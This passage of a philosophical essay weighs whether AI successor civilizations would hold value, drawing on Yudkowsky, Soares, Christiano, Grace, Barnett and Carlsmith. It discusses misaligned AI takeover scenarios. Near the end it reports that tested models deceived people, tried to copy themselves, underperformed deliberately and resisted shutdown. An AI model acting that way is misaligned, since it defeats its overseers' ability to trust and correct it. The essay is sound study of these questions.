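Mogensen also thinks autonomy might give a being moral standing even if nothing could benefit or harm it, because we might have a duty not to interfere with its choices. He suspects, though, that real autonomy requires consciousness, because a rational agent's beliefs need justification, which conscious experience may provide.

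Pursuing other goals doesn't tend to produce this kind of freedom, and often works against it. A paperclip maximizer would refuse to switch to making staples because it would then make fewer paperclips. Most capable agents have a similar reason to protect their present ends from revision. They will be flexible about methods, but they will want to reconsider their final ends only if they already care about finding out what is worth wanting.

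### Comparing the published lists

Frankena, a twentieth-century American moral philosopher, drew up a long list of things that people have thought good in themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* reproduces it and says that almost every philosopher who has discussed what is good in itself will find their answer on it. The list at least roughly covers all the goods discussed here except distinct individuals, and it includes others such as health, power and a good reputation. It is also popular among people who write about AI, and Yudkowsky gave it its own page, *frankena goods*.

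Frankena listed candidates for intrinsic value and didn't claim that a good society needs all of them. Alexander's list is more like a set of conditions, because it names what he hopes Page and the accelerationists are thinking about when they welcome AI successors. The short list in *Value is Fragile* describes a future Yudkowsky thinks we would prefer to paperclips, and he says it leaves out many details.

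Faggella's list is the shortest. According to Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that may not include humans*, Faggella's worthy successor would be more capable and more intelligent than the whole human race, better at surviving, and "(subsequently)" higher in moral value. A paperclip maximizer could easily surpass us in the first three. Whether a successor is worthy therefore depends on its moral value, and "subsequently" suggests that he expects this to follow from the other three. We have seen little reason to expect that. His comparison of consciousness to a flame adds a real condition, and Vox reports that he hopes AI will produce kinds of bliss we could never dream of.

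| Good | Alexander | Yudkowsky's short list | Faggella | Frankena | Would a capable agent have it as a means? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Distinct individuals | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Separate centers, perhaps with identical ends |
| Novelty | Not listed | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Only while exploring pays |
| Contact with reality | Not listed | Yes | Not listed | Truth and knowledge | Yes, for whoever makes the decisions |
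| Concern for others | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Love, friendship and justice | Cooperation, but not affection |
| Art | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Beauty and aesthetic experience | Probably not |
| Curiosity | Yes | Learning and discovery | Not listed | Knowledge and understanding | Useful research only |
| Freedom to choose ends | Not listed | Yes | Not listed | Freedom in general | No, most would protect their ends |

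Consciousness is the only good on all four lists. More surprisingly, only Frankena's mentions love or kindness. The other three may omit them only because they're short. Alexander says separately that aliens who came to kill us wouldn't be as superior as they thought, and Yudkowsky plainly values friendship elsewhere. But someone who used Faggella's definition as a checklist could approve a civilization of brilliant, happy creatures that didn't help their wounded.

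### The same goods or the same kinds of good

A demand for art could require successors to have songs and paintings, or only something of the same kind, perhaps in a form we would never recognize. The stricter demand is hard to defend, because a medieval monk might not have recognized a film as art, and our descendants will surely make things that would baffle us. Neither Alexander nor Yudkowsky makes it. Alexander's optimistic story includes art we couldn't understand, and in *Value is Fragile* Yudkowsky is happy to imagine strange beings who trade "unimaginable goods" and pursue objectives that make no sense to us. Frankena's headings are also broad. He didn't list communion with God separately, because he thought it came under knowledge and love.

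If we stretch the headings too far, however, they stop excluding anything, and even paperclips could count as the maximizer's art. We can avoid this by looking at what the paperclips do in its life. People linger over works of art and can come to understand them better, but the maximizer gets nothing from looking at a paperclip and would melt it down at once if that led to two more. Carlsmith jokes that one of his paperclip-loving humans sometimes just stands there looking at them, and for that man the paperclips in his garage may be a strange form of art.

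On this weaker demand, consciousness is the hardest good to give up. Successors could have experiences completely foreign to us, such as a sense of magnetism or an emotion we have no name for, but most people will want there to be someone whose life can go well. Successors would also need something to do or enjoy for its own sake, which could replace both art and curiosity. They would need some concern for one another if any of them might need help, though it might look nothing like human love. Two machines that made great sacrifices to repair each other, and minded when they failed, would probably satisfy us.

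A successor civilization would not need distinct individuals, because a single rich mind could be worthwhile. Its members would not need freedom to choose their ends either if happy collies and moon polishers have good lives, although many people will think their civilization poorer without it. People disagree about whether it would need novelty and contact with reality, even in unfamiliar forms. Those who think happiness is good however often it repeats, and however mistaken the happy person is, will not insist on either. Others will say that a galaxy of identical, deceived and contented dreamers lacks most of what would make it valuable.

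## How much is lost when one good is missing

A successor could have most of the goods people care about and still lack one of them. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) is the best-known argument that this could ruin everything. He claims that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless goals inherited from human morals shape it. The inheritance must be reliable and detailed, and it must include our "metamorals", roughly the standards we use to decide whether a change in our morals is an improvement. His argument has three premises:

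- Humans value several different things for their own sake.
- Some of these matter so much that a future lacking just one of them would be nearly worthless, however much it had of the others.
- A future that human morals didn't shape would almost certainly lack at least one of them.

The *fragility of value* is the claim that losing one good can make a future nearly worthless. "Not every single blow will shatter all value", Yudkowsky writes, but he thinks more than one kind of loss would do so on its own. His examples are the loss of novelty, contact with reality and consciousness. He could consistently say that a galaxy without jokes would be only a little worse. The claim that successors would lack an essential good is a separate prediction.

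Fragility also differs from complexity. *Complexity of value* presents the idea that almost any simple goal we could give an AI would be the wrong one. But complicated things needn't be fragile. A library with a million books is hardly worse for losing one, while a four-digit combination lock stays shut if you get only three digits right. We couldn't tell from even a very long list of human goods how much we lose when one is missing, because that depends on how the goods combine.

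### Averaging, multiplying and thresholds

Suppose we score a civilization from 0 to 1 on each of consciousness, art and discovery. A score of 0.5 for consciousness might mean that half its members are conscious. If the civilization scores 0.5 on all three, the average is 0.5, but multiplying the scores gives 0.125. If it has no art but scores 1 on the other two, the average is 0.67 and the product is 0.

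We could instead use a threshold. For example, a civilization might be worth the average of its scores, or nothing if any score is below 0.3.

A mixed rule comes closer to Yudkowsky's claim than any of these rules. If we average, losing one good never removes all of a civilization's value, and if we multiply, or set a threshold for every good, it always does. We could instead average art and discovery, which can partly replace each other, and then multiply the result by consciousness. Losing art would then halve the civilization's value, while losing consciousness would reduce it to zero. Yudkowsky thinks more than one good is essential, so his own rule would need at least one more multiplier.

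| Consciousness | Art | Discovery | Average | Product | Threshold of 0.3 | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The last row shows that a small shortfall in one good lowers a civilization's value only slightly under most conditions, even with rules that set the value to zero when that good is completely absent. Near a threshold, however, a drop in art from 0.31 to 0.29 reduces the civilization's value from 0.77 to 0. Small shortfalls in many goods can also cause a large loss when the rule multiplies them, since fifty goods at 0.9 each have a product of about 0.005.

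We shouldn't take the exact numbers seriously. If we multiply the scores, replacing art, at 0.5, with music and painting, at 0.5 each, halves the civilization's value even though the civilization hasn't changed. The rules also can't produce a result below zero, although a civilization that feels pain and cares for nobody might be worse than none.

To learn which rule human standards follow, we have to go back to particular cases, such as the cloud people with one good removed, rather than rely on arithmetic. Most people seem to treat consciousness as something like a multiplier, but they don't seem to treat art that way.

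### Very good futures that fall far short

In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) asks how close humanity would come to the best possible future if it merely avoided disaster. One of the essays, written with Fin Moorhouse, rates futures on a scale where human extinction with no morally valuable successor is 0 and a future in which things go exceptionally well is 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between those two, and anything above 0.5 is "mostly great". A future without humans can still score well if their successors are valuable enough.

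MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Wars have stopped, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. They argue that this world, which many people would think about as good as things can get, could still miss most of the value that was possible. It might be tiny compared with what its people could have built. Its people might own digital minds as mere software, and so make those minds' lives much worse than they could have been. If only pleasure matters, the resources that support their rich lives of friendship and discovery would have been better spent on simple machines that feel bliss. But if other things matter too, a future full of such machines could be a terrible waste. In many of these cases the inhabitants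 would be content and might never notice that anything was wrong.

They suggest that the value of a future may behave like the product of several factors. In their simplest model, the factors are independent and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03. Three futures in four are worth less than 0.034, and only one in a thousand is worth more than about 0.48. A single low factor can cause most of the loss. In one of their examples, six factors average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021 because one of them is 0.03.

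This model shows what would follow if goods multiplied, but gives no evidence that they do. To make the idea plausible, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a future to a person who has everything but suffers from chronic pain or severe depression. That person's wellbeing might be closer to the median than to that of the luckiest people alive. This seems right, but most people with a median level of wellbeing are glad to be alive. The comparison supports the view that one flaw can remove much of a future's value, but not that it can remove almost all of it.

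### Fussy and easygoing views

A moral view is *fussy* if very few futures are mostly great by its standards, and *easygoing* if many are. More precisely, MacAskill and Moorhouse call a view fussy if a mostly great future would be very unlikely, say less than 1 percent, when nobody makes a serious effort to bring about the best outcome.

On an *unbounded* view, there is no limit to how good the world can be. On the most plausible views of this kind, the value we can achieve is roughly proportional to the resources we use. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way, one of some 20 billion galaxies within reach, would achieve about one twenty-billionth of the value possible. Settling all the galaxies wouldn't be enough either, because the best uses of resources are probably far better than most others. The settlers would also have to use nearly all the resources in almost exactly the right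 way.

These views have an unattractive consequence. They rank a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, above a guaranteed common-sense utopia confined to our solar system. Many people would avoid this by putting a ceiling on value, which is what makes a view *bounded*. If the ceiling is low enough, it might seem that a civilization could get close to it fairly easily. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that most bounded views are fussy anyway, depending on how the ceiling works:

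- **A ceiling on the value of the whole universe.** There are probably a vast number of other civilizations, so ours adds very little to the total. Over such a small range a curve is almost a straight line, so value is again roughly proportional to resources.
- **A low ceiling on what humanity adds, with goods and bads counted separately.** Suppose one flourishing solar system takes us halfway to the ceiling, and one miserable solar system costs us just as much. Even if joy fills all the other stars in reach, perhaps 10<sup>22</sup> of them, the goods can't rise above their ceiling to make up for the misery. The future then can't be mostly great.
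- **A low ceiling on what humanity adds, with bads subtracted from goods first.** This view really is easygoing. But if a million galaxies of misery exactly balanced the happy ones, adding one utopian solar system would turn a universe no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

In an illustrative table, common-sense utopia scores 0.8 on two bounded views and 0.0001 (standing for any tiny positive amount) on an unbounded one. But its hundred billion people are equally happy whichever view we use. The score differs because it compares their world with the best one, which is enormously better on the unbounded view. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that many futures with low scores would be "truly wonderful, in absolute terms".

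Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* makes the stronger claim that a future without an essential good is "dull" and "pointless", and that we wouldn't mourn it. Someone can accept everything in the essay on common-sense utopia and still deny this.

### Omissions and small errors

Each of Yudkowsky's examples removes a good completely. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that we can learn little from this about smaller differences in values. A face without a nose doesn't look like a normal face, so we could call human faces "fragile" in the same sense. But a child drawing from memory is much more likely than a machine trained on thousands of photographs to leave out the nose. The machine may get the nose slightly wrong, but we will still see a face. She thinks forgetting boredom is likewise a mistake people make when they try to write down human values from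 memory. Carlsmith repeats her point that Yudkowsky's examples are very particular kinds of small difference.

If Grace is right, a successor with slightly different values might be like the last row of our table. She says she can't think of a concrete small difference that would be catastrophic. A successor might have a slightly different concept of justice, or care a little more about satisfaction and a little less about joy, but it is hard to see why either would ruin the universe. She also says that human values form a region rather than a single point, because people would probably still disagree after long reflection. A future run by a successor inside that region would be no worse for us, on average, than one run by other humans. In an earlier post, *But exactly how complex and fragile*, she suggested that slightly wrong values might lead to a "wondrous utopia", though not the best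 one.

Yudkowsky seems to think small differences are dangerous too. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that if we had an exact, 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and began to alter it, the value an AI created by following it would fall off rapidly. The best argument Carlsmith has found for this comes from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful once people aim at it:

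- Two slightly different sets of values mostly agree about familiar situations.
- A very powerful agent searches far beyond those situations for whatever is best by its own values.
- In that much larger space, the two sets of values no longer go together, so the best outcome by one could be almost anything by the other.
- By our standards, then, we should expect the agent's favorite outcome to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter.

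Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, gives an example with human values. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that we should give to charity and not rob the poor. But if each group pushed its principles to the limit, the utilitarians might cover the universe with rats on heroin, and the believers might have everyone sing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is conclusive. Someone would have to explain when and why two similar sets of values diverge, and two concepts of justice might largely agree even in very strange situations. He also worries that the argument proves too much, because it applies to differences between humans. Some of his friends would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss, or with pleasant experiences that had no connection to reality. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, and Carlsmith's friends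 still held these views after reflection, their ideal universe would be about as worthless to him as a paperclip maximizer's. Even two people who wanted to fill the universe with pleasure might each find the other's universe worthless, because they had slightly different ideas of the best pleasure. Few people believe that their neighbors' ideal universes would be worthless. Carlsmith expects that a great many humans, given the power to shape the universe, would create something far better than paperclips.

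Carlsmith has friends who don't consider novelty or contact with reality essential. Consciousness is a much safer example of an essential good for Yudkowsky to use, although Carlsmith knows a few people who doubt that even consciousness is essential.

Much of the danger in the argument depends on the assumption that a single agent controls everything and pursues its goal to the limit. We don't know what our neighbors would do with the whole universe, because other people and institutions hold them in check. A balance of power might also keep a successor civilization from the worst extremes, but Carlsmith points out that it wouldn't be enough by itself. If some agents wanted only staples and others only thumbtacks, they might trade peacefully for a billion years without producing anything we care about.

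### The octopus and the paperclip

In another objection, one of Yudkowsky's critics says he values an octopus's life much less than a human life, but more than a tiny paperclip. Animals that feel pleasure and pain tend to evolve repeatedly, so a world shaped by the goals of some other evolved species probably wouldn't be nearly worthless. Anyone who disagrees has to say where in our ancestry worth disappears. If *Homo erectus* mattered, it is hard to see why chimpanzees don't, and the same goes for each more distant relative. It seems more natural to say that worth falls gradually as minds become less like ours, in which case some artificial minds might be worth something too.

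However, worth can fall steeply even if it never drops all at once. To refute Yudkowsky, the critic must show that it falls slowly enough for quite alien minds to keep a good deal of it. The critic can't show this from our ancestry, which contains only animals related to us.

The octopuses are a better objection to Yudkowsky's conclusion than to the fragility of value. Octopuses didn't inherit human morals, so if a future run by them would have value, a future can have value without being shaped by human morals. But octopuses probably have experiences. If we imagine otherwise identical creatures that feel nothing, many people will think that most or all of their value is gone, as we would expect if consciousness were essential. Octopuses may have enough of the essential goods even though they got them without our help.

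A second person agreed with the critic. Someone else replied to him that if humans died out and clever octopuses built a civilization with art, music and science, that would be great for the octopuses but worth nothing by human values. The critic's ally answered by imagining a switch that decides whether such octopuses or nobody will follow us. He would choose the octopuses, and would even give something up to make sure of it. I suspect most people would agree. If so, the octopus civilization is worth something by their standards, even if they think it would be a very poor substitute for ours.

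### Poor by comparison

A future can be far worse than the best possible one and still be far from worthless. Suppose the best future would contain a billion flourishing galaxies, and a successor civilization fills only one. On an unbounded view, this future has a billionth of the best future's value, which is almost the same as the zero we would give a galaxy of paperclips. But unlike the paperclip galaxy, it might contain trillions of creatures with good lives.

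To decide whether to be glad that a successor exists, we should look at what it contains. Nobody would be indifferent to the cloud people just because another species could have used their planets a thousand times better. But we would have reason not to welcome them at all if they lacked something without which their lives were worthless, or if their civilization contained more misery than good.

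How far a successor falls short of the best possible one matters more when we can still choose. If people could build either of two successors, and one would flourish a thousand times more than the other, building the lesser one would be a terrible mistake, even if its members would have wonderful lives. The same reasoning could count against creating any successor yet, if waiting would probably lead to a much better one. So someone who values repeated happiness might be glad to discover a galaxy of contented dreamers but still oppose creating one.

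## The claim that cosmopolitan values do not come free

Some people are hopeful about creating successors because they expect any very intelligent mind to lead an interesting life and to be glad when others do too. Nate Soares argued against relying on this in his essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). He would welcome a future full of artificial and alien minds having fun in ways he could barely understand, but he doesn't expect AI to produce one.

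Soares distinguishes two kinds of human desire. He likes vanilla ice cream more than chocolate, which is a selfish desire. He also wants everyone to have ice cream they enjoy, and alien minds to get alien satisfaction from whatever they want. He doesn't care whether an AI shares his taste for vanilla. He does care whether it shares the inclusive desire, and he thinks many of his critics assume that it will, as if being broad-minded made a value less human. His argument goes roughly like this:

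- People who would welcome strange minds do so because of a value that humans happen to have.
- Minds can want many different things, and neither intelligence nor consciousness forces a mind to share that value.
- An intelligent mind also need not enjoy its own existence, or create others who enjoy theirs.
- An AI could therefore take over the future and fill it with nothing that even the most broad-minded human would value.
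- So being open to strange minds gives us no reason to trust whatever AI we happen to build.

He illustrates the second premise with a parable. Humans reach the stars and meet the drones of an Ant Queen, who say they would love to murder everyone and lay eggs in the corpses, but offer to trade because the humans are too strong. The humans learn that the queen is sentient and ask whether all sentient life naturally respects other sentient life. "No", the drones reply, "that's a you thing". The queen understands what humans are but has no interest in their welfare, and their fondness for her doesn't change that.

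In a second parable, two engineers reassure each other that their AI won't be obsessed with one simple goal, which pleases one of them because he values complexity. The AI then burns every human for fuel, along with the children of young alien civilizations, and fills the galaxies with puppet shows. Vaguely human figures dance and speak in them, and no two speeches are alike. Nobody watches the shows, and the AI, which never had feelings, took itself apart long ago to leave more material for them.

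Soares says the essay states his position rather than defending it at length. The parables show that a mind could be intelligent without being cosmopolitan, and that complicated ends can be worthless, but they can't show how often either would happen. The claim that cosmopolitan values don't come free is also modest, because they might still be easy to obtain. To predict a desolate future, Soares also needs his most disputed premise, that AIs built by present methods will probably lack the values he cares about.

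Some people would reject the second premise because they think any sufficiently clever mind would discover moral truths and act on them. But if value depends on valuers, the queen has no such truths to discover apart from what someone cares about. A more modest objection is that human values may have causes that would affect other minds too. Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, criticizes treating human values as an arbitrary set of bits that we can't explain. He may be right, but values can have good explanations without being universal. For example, evolution can explain why cats enjoy hunting and cows don't.

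### What the dispute is about

Alignment theorists think that they and the successionists care about an equally wide range of beings and disagree only about what an AI would do. They predict that agents with random goals would achieve less than a tiny fraction of the value that the universe's resources make possible, a prediction Yudkowsky suggests calling the "fragility of cosmopolitan value." They mean value as judged by someone who fully understands the result and tries hard to take an embracing view of it, not by an ordinary person who recoils from anything odd.

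This standard is more generous than the one in the original fragility thesis, so nobody can dismiss the prediction as squeamishness. But the prediction is about random goals, and developers don't choose an AI's goals at random. Someone could accept it and still expect training to produce goals much closer to ours.

Soares agrees that the disagreement is factual. In the discussion of his essay, he said that if he believed AIs would naturally have inclusive values, he would be much more in favor of accelerating AI. He said Sutton and Hanson wrongly expect this. Christiano, who took the other side in the debate about human kindness, thought Soares had misunderstood both men. Christiano had once asked Sutton, who agreed that, other things being equal, it would be better to hand the future to human uploads than to powerful AIs.

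If Christiano's report is right, Sutton doesn't assume that the AIs' values will be as good as ours. He accepts that we might lose something, but objects to the alternative, which he expects to be a society where AIs are enslaved to humans forever. The disagreement is still partly factual, but the factual question is now whether people could keep control of AIs without enslaving them. It is also partly about fairness to AIs, which Soares's argument doesn't address.

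### Rough odds for four futures

A year earlier, Soares had explained how he could welcome aliens and still fear AI. His collaborator Rob Bensinger asked him how likely various outcomes were in four scenarios, and they sorted the outcomes into seven bins:

- strong utopia
- weak utopia
- a "pretty good" outcome
- a conscious "meh" outcome
- an unconscious "meh" outcome
- weak dystopia
- strong dystopia

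The scenarios differ in who shapes the future. The first involves a *superintelligence* (an AI far more capable than any human) that does what people would ideally want. Soares described his numbers as very rough, unstable and off the cuff. They were personal judgments with no quantitative model behind them.

| Who shapes the future | Soares's judgment |
|---|---|
| Humans with aligned superintelligence | By far the best; doing without superintelligence would probably make the future orders of magnitude worse |
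| Humans who never build superintelligence | 50% that evolved aliens overrun us, 30% that an AI built by aliens does, 20% that we keep control |
| Aliens who get what they would want on reflection | Much better than an empty universe, but much worse than what humans would want on reflection |
| Misaligned AI | A "valueless wasteland" by default |

Soares is most hesitant about aliens. He thinks very bad cases, such as conscious sadists, are fairly rare, but he suspects he would prefer a small amount of badly organized human fun to a great deal of what an alien ant queen wants. He also thinks it would be good for humans to meet aliens someday, even though humans would then control less of the universe, because both sides might gain from it.

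His main doubt is whether the aliens would be sentient. Assuming his understanding of consciousness contains no huge mistakes, he puts the probability that many advanced alien species are sentient, rather than few, at about a quarter to a third. He thinks there is about a one in four chance that his understanding does contain a huge mistake. He expects AIs built by anything like current methods to have even less in common with us than aliens do.

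Soares imagines a time machine to show that something can steer the world without experiencing anything. The machine carries out a random series of actions, and if the universe hasn't filled with paperclips, it resets time and tries another series. Someone watching only the final attempt would see factories spreading across the stars and defending themselves against attack, as if a brilliant mind had planned it, even though the machine never plans, learns or thinks.

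Soares says that nobody could build the time-resetting machine, but natural selection is real and produced eyes and wings without a mind. The machine example shows that, in principle, powerful steering doesn't require experience. It is weaker evidence about AIs, which can't reset time and have to predict what will work. Prediction may or may not involve whatever makes us conscious. Soares adds that our intuitions are a poor guide here, because we readily imagine rich inner lives for stick figures in comic strips.

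His numbers are one person's guesses and weak evidence about the universe. For instance, he guesses that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with AI, based only on a general sense that alignment is hard but not *that* hard. But his ranking is consistent with his essay. He would be glad for many alien civilizations to exist, even though he would never choose them over a human one, and he thinks a misaligned AI would probably leave nothing he could be glad about.

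### Whether the examples are too bleak

Soares asked Christiano to put the opposing view, held by people such as Sutton and Hanson, in his own words. In Christiano's summary, they think examples such as the paperclip maximizer depend on the unrealistic assumption that an AI would make something sterile. If an AI filled the universe with one dull pattern repeated forever, we would understandably lose any wish to respect it. But if "paperclip" stands for something strange and complicated that means nothing to us, and that came from the same sort of messy process that produced our own desires, they think the example gives us no reason not to respect the AI.

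Soares replied that he wrote the puppet-show parable to answer this point, since its shows are complicated and come from many drives that the AI learned in training. Christiano answered that he thought readers find the parable so upsetting because the shows still sound silly and simple, and because the AI kills everyone along the way.

We can test this by changing the story. Suppose the AI kills nobody and uses only galaxies that nobody else will ever reach. Instead of puppet shows, it stages beautiful operas, each one different, but still no listener, performer or composer feels anything. As with the unconscious cloud people, most of us won't think anybody is flourishing there. If we instead give the puppets in the original story feelings and let them enjoy their silly dances, their galaxies begin to seem worth having.

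The parable depends mostly on the absence of anyone who enjoys the result, which Soares stipulates, and less on silliness or murder. The opposing view is right that strange ends can have value, and Soares, who wants aliens to satisfy their alien desires, doesn't deny it. The remaining dispute is whether anyone would enjoy the strange ends that a real AI pursued.

### A small amount of kindness

Even if an AI had mostly alien ends, it might care a little about people. Christiano agrees that cosmopolitan values don't come free, and he thinks an AI takeover has about a 50 percent chance of killing billions. But he objects to the confident prediction that a powerful AI would care so little about us that it would use us for our atoms. He uses "care" as in the debate about human kindness, to mean only that the AI would be willing to use a small share of its resources on what existing weak creatures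 want.

An AI could be kind to humans with a minute share of its resources. If there are about 10<sup>22</sup> stars within reach, a trillionth of them is ten billion, which would be ample for a species that has only ever used one. Christiano says that Soares and Yudkowsky seem to think there is a 90 percent chance that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to this. He thinks people already devote well over a millionth of their resources to weaker creatures, so he finds it odd to be confident that AIs would be at least a million times less kind.

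According to Christiano, Yudkowsky thinks human kindness had about ten contributing causes. For instance, our ancestors needed to trade favors but weren't clever enough to keep exact track of them, and people use empathy to predict one another. As Christiano understands him, Yudkowsky gives aliens perhaps a 5 percent chance of being kind, and AIs almost none, because their histories would be different from ours.

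Christiano thinks that kindness having many causes makes it more likely in other minds, not less. A single cause might be peculiar to humans, but if any of ten things can contribute to kindness, other minds will probably have some of those ten or others like them. For example, AIs learn to imitate people who are often kind, and their makers reward them for seeming kind. Someone might object that humans are expecting to find their own peculiar trait everywhere, as if they expected AIs to like art. Christiano answers that any species about to build a powerful AI would ask whether the AI would be kind to it, so the question doesn't come from a human quirk.

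He concedes that one opposing argument has some force. Evolution shaped humans while they were still rather stupid, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. If kindness lowered the AI's reward for long enough, training would eventually remove the kindness.

In reply, Soares said there are many ways to care about what weak creatures want, and that most of them wouldn't do us much good. An AI might grant people's wishes so literally that only the most careful of them survived. An AI that tried to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up. Soares accepts that an AI could work out what humans would consider the right answer, but he doubts that it would care about that answer rather than a similar one. By the end of the discussion, he took more seriously the possibility that an AI would keep people alive and warp them into something it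 preferred.

Another participant asked why an AI that had picked up a trace of kindness from us wouldn't also pick up a trace of our pleasure in having power over others. Christiano accepted that an AI might care about humans in ways they would hate, and denied only that it would be indifferent to them.

Later contributors to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* added other reasons for doubt. One points out that people spend some money on animal welfare but much more on eating animals, so a small preference for kindness may be outweighed by a larger, conflicting one. Others argue that competition would gradually eliminate small preferences for kindness, because AIs that devote no resources to humans would spread faster. Competition would matter less if AIs learned to make binding agreements before they had competed for long.

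One contributor argues that sparing humans would take too many resources, since even working out how much sunlight to leave us might use more than the AI gained. This seems unlikely for a mind with a whole star to draw on. The contributor's better point is that kindness requires the greatest sacrifice at the beginning, when the AI has only Earth to work with and humans live on it.

Even if Christiano is right, though, slight kindness could save humanity without making the successor worthwhile. Our descendants might live happily around ten billion stars while the AI used the other 99.9999999999 percent for puppet shows. Spending a trillionth of its resources on leaving weak creatures alone also falls far short of the cosmopolitan delight in strange minds that Soares hoped to give AIs.

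### Minds trained on human culture

In 2024, the researcher Matthew Barnett challenged the expectation that unaligned AIs would have random goals. Developers first *pretrain* a large language model, which means training it to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by humans. That text is full of human ideas about what is worth wanting, so Barnett expects even a badly aligned AI to end up with preferences somewhat like ours. He accepts that an AI could understand human values without sharing them, but he sees little reason to expect its goals to be as perverse as maximizing paperclips.

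Barnett thinks ends that look arbitrary could give someone real satisfaction. A desire for a luxury wristwatch seems no worthier in itself than an AI's desire for a paperclip, but getting the watch may still make a person happy. A civilization of conscious paperclip maximizers could likewise enjoy their work. Christiano had earlier compared AIs to corporations rather than children, and imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximizing its version of profit. Barnett replies that even this successor might be conscious.

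He suspects that consciousness arises naturally in sufficiently sophisticated minds. Many people think octopuses are conscious, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in both lineages, it may not be a rare accident. Several leading theories also explain consciousness by general features of information processing that machines could share.

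Soares guesses the opposite, that consciousness is a fairly contingent result of our evolutionary history. The octopus is better evidence than the time machine because it is a real case rather than a thought experiment. But octopuses and humans both evolved as animals that had to keep a vulnerable body alive, and both have brains made of neurons, so their resemblance is better evidence about evolved aliens than about AIs.

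Barnett compares unaligned AIs with aligned ones and is skeptical of the aligned ones too. Apart from having children, people seldom want to create conscious beings for those beings' own sake, and they often breed animals for meat. If AIs served human wishes, he expects most would work to supply goods for existing people and would be conscious only if conscious workers happened to be cheaper. He concludes that aligning AIs with human preferences might be roughly neutral for a total utilitarian, who wants to maximize total welfare regardless of who has it. He still thinks alignment clearly matters for people alive today.

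This comparison is a useful reminder that a human future could also go badly, but it could be true because both futures were poor. It also leaves out much of what human standards include besides total welfare. Someone who wants the future to include friendship or discovery needs to know what the AIs would do with their time, as well as whether they would be content.

His point about training data is probably his best, although it also supports less hopeful predictions. A contributor to the later discussion of slight kindness notes that humans have ranged from Buddha to Stalin, and that a model trained to imitate people could imitate any of them under the right conditions. Another expects an AI based on such a model to be about as kind as people are, unless further training changes that. Its makers might make it kinder by rewarding helpful behavior, or less kind by rewarding success at goals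 that favor grabbing power.

### What current systems seem to value

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, reconstructs its central argument:

- Anything like current techniques will give AIs a complex tangle of strange drives that happened to earn rewards in training.
- What such AIs want most is a world that humans would consider basically worthless.
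- If the AIs are superintelligent, they will be able to take over and get it.
- So if we build superintelligence this way, we will end up with a basically worthless world.

Carlsmith isn't sure about the first premise. Natural selection couldn't make our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because nobody had that idea until recently. But AIs learn what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness" very early in training, which makes these ideas more likely to shape their goals. When researchers look inside current models, they often find concepts that humans recognize, though they may miss concepts that humans don't. Fairly simple training has also made the models behave well in many situations unlike those in training.

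He complains that pessimists count only the bad cases. Many of them treated the alarming behavior of the Bing chatbot that called itself Sydney as evidence that alignment was hard, so they should also treat the lack of more such incidents as evidence that it is easier than they thought.

By the time Carlsmith wrote, models had already behaved in worrying ways in tests, deceiving people, trying to copy themselves elsewhere, deliberately performing badly and resisting being shut down. But they mostly did so for reasons that humans could understand, such as being helpful, preventing harm or finishing a task. Some may have wanted power or survival for its own sake. Carlsmith had not seen an especially worrying case in which a model went rogue for a truly alien goal, though he warned that this could change fast.

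Even so, he got a creepy impression of a "strange, alien mind" from the reasoning that models wrote out in tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AIs deceive their developers. He thinks it quite plausible that current models' motives would look very strange if we understood them properly. He was about to start a job at Anthropic, which builds such models, and said he was speaking only for himself.

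An end can also be easy to understand without being worthwhile. If a successor sought power for its own sake, its motive would be familiar from human history, but its galaxies might be as bleak as the puppet shows. A successor that cared only about finishing tasks might invent pointless ones forever once nobody was left to set them. A model's considerate behavior also doesn't show that it enjoys anything, because it learned from text by considerate people. The evidence Carlsmith describes therefore counts against random ends much more than it supports the hope that an AI would fill the universe with happy lives.

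Carlsmith's main reply to the book doesn't depend on AIs having human motives. He uses Yudkowsky's terms to distinguish two kinds of AI. A *sovereign* AI wants exactly what we would want on reflection, so we could let it arrange all the galaxies without ever correcting it. A *corrigible* AI doesn't share our values so exactly but somehow stays safe anyway. Carlsmith wants AIs of roughly the second kind, which follow instructions and refuse chances to seize power, and he thinks they could be safe even if their motives were rather alien. He compares them to image classifiers, which make some mistakes no human would make but can still be reliable enough to use.

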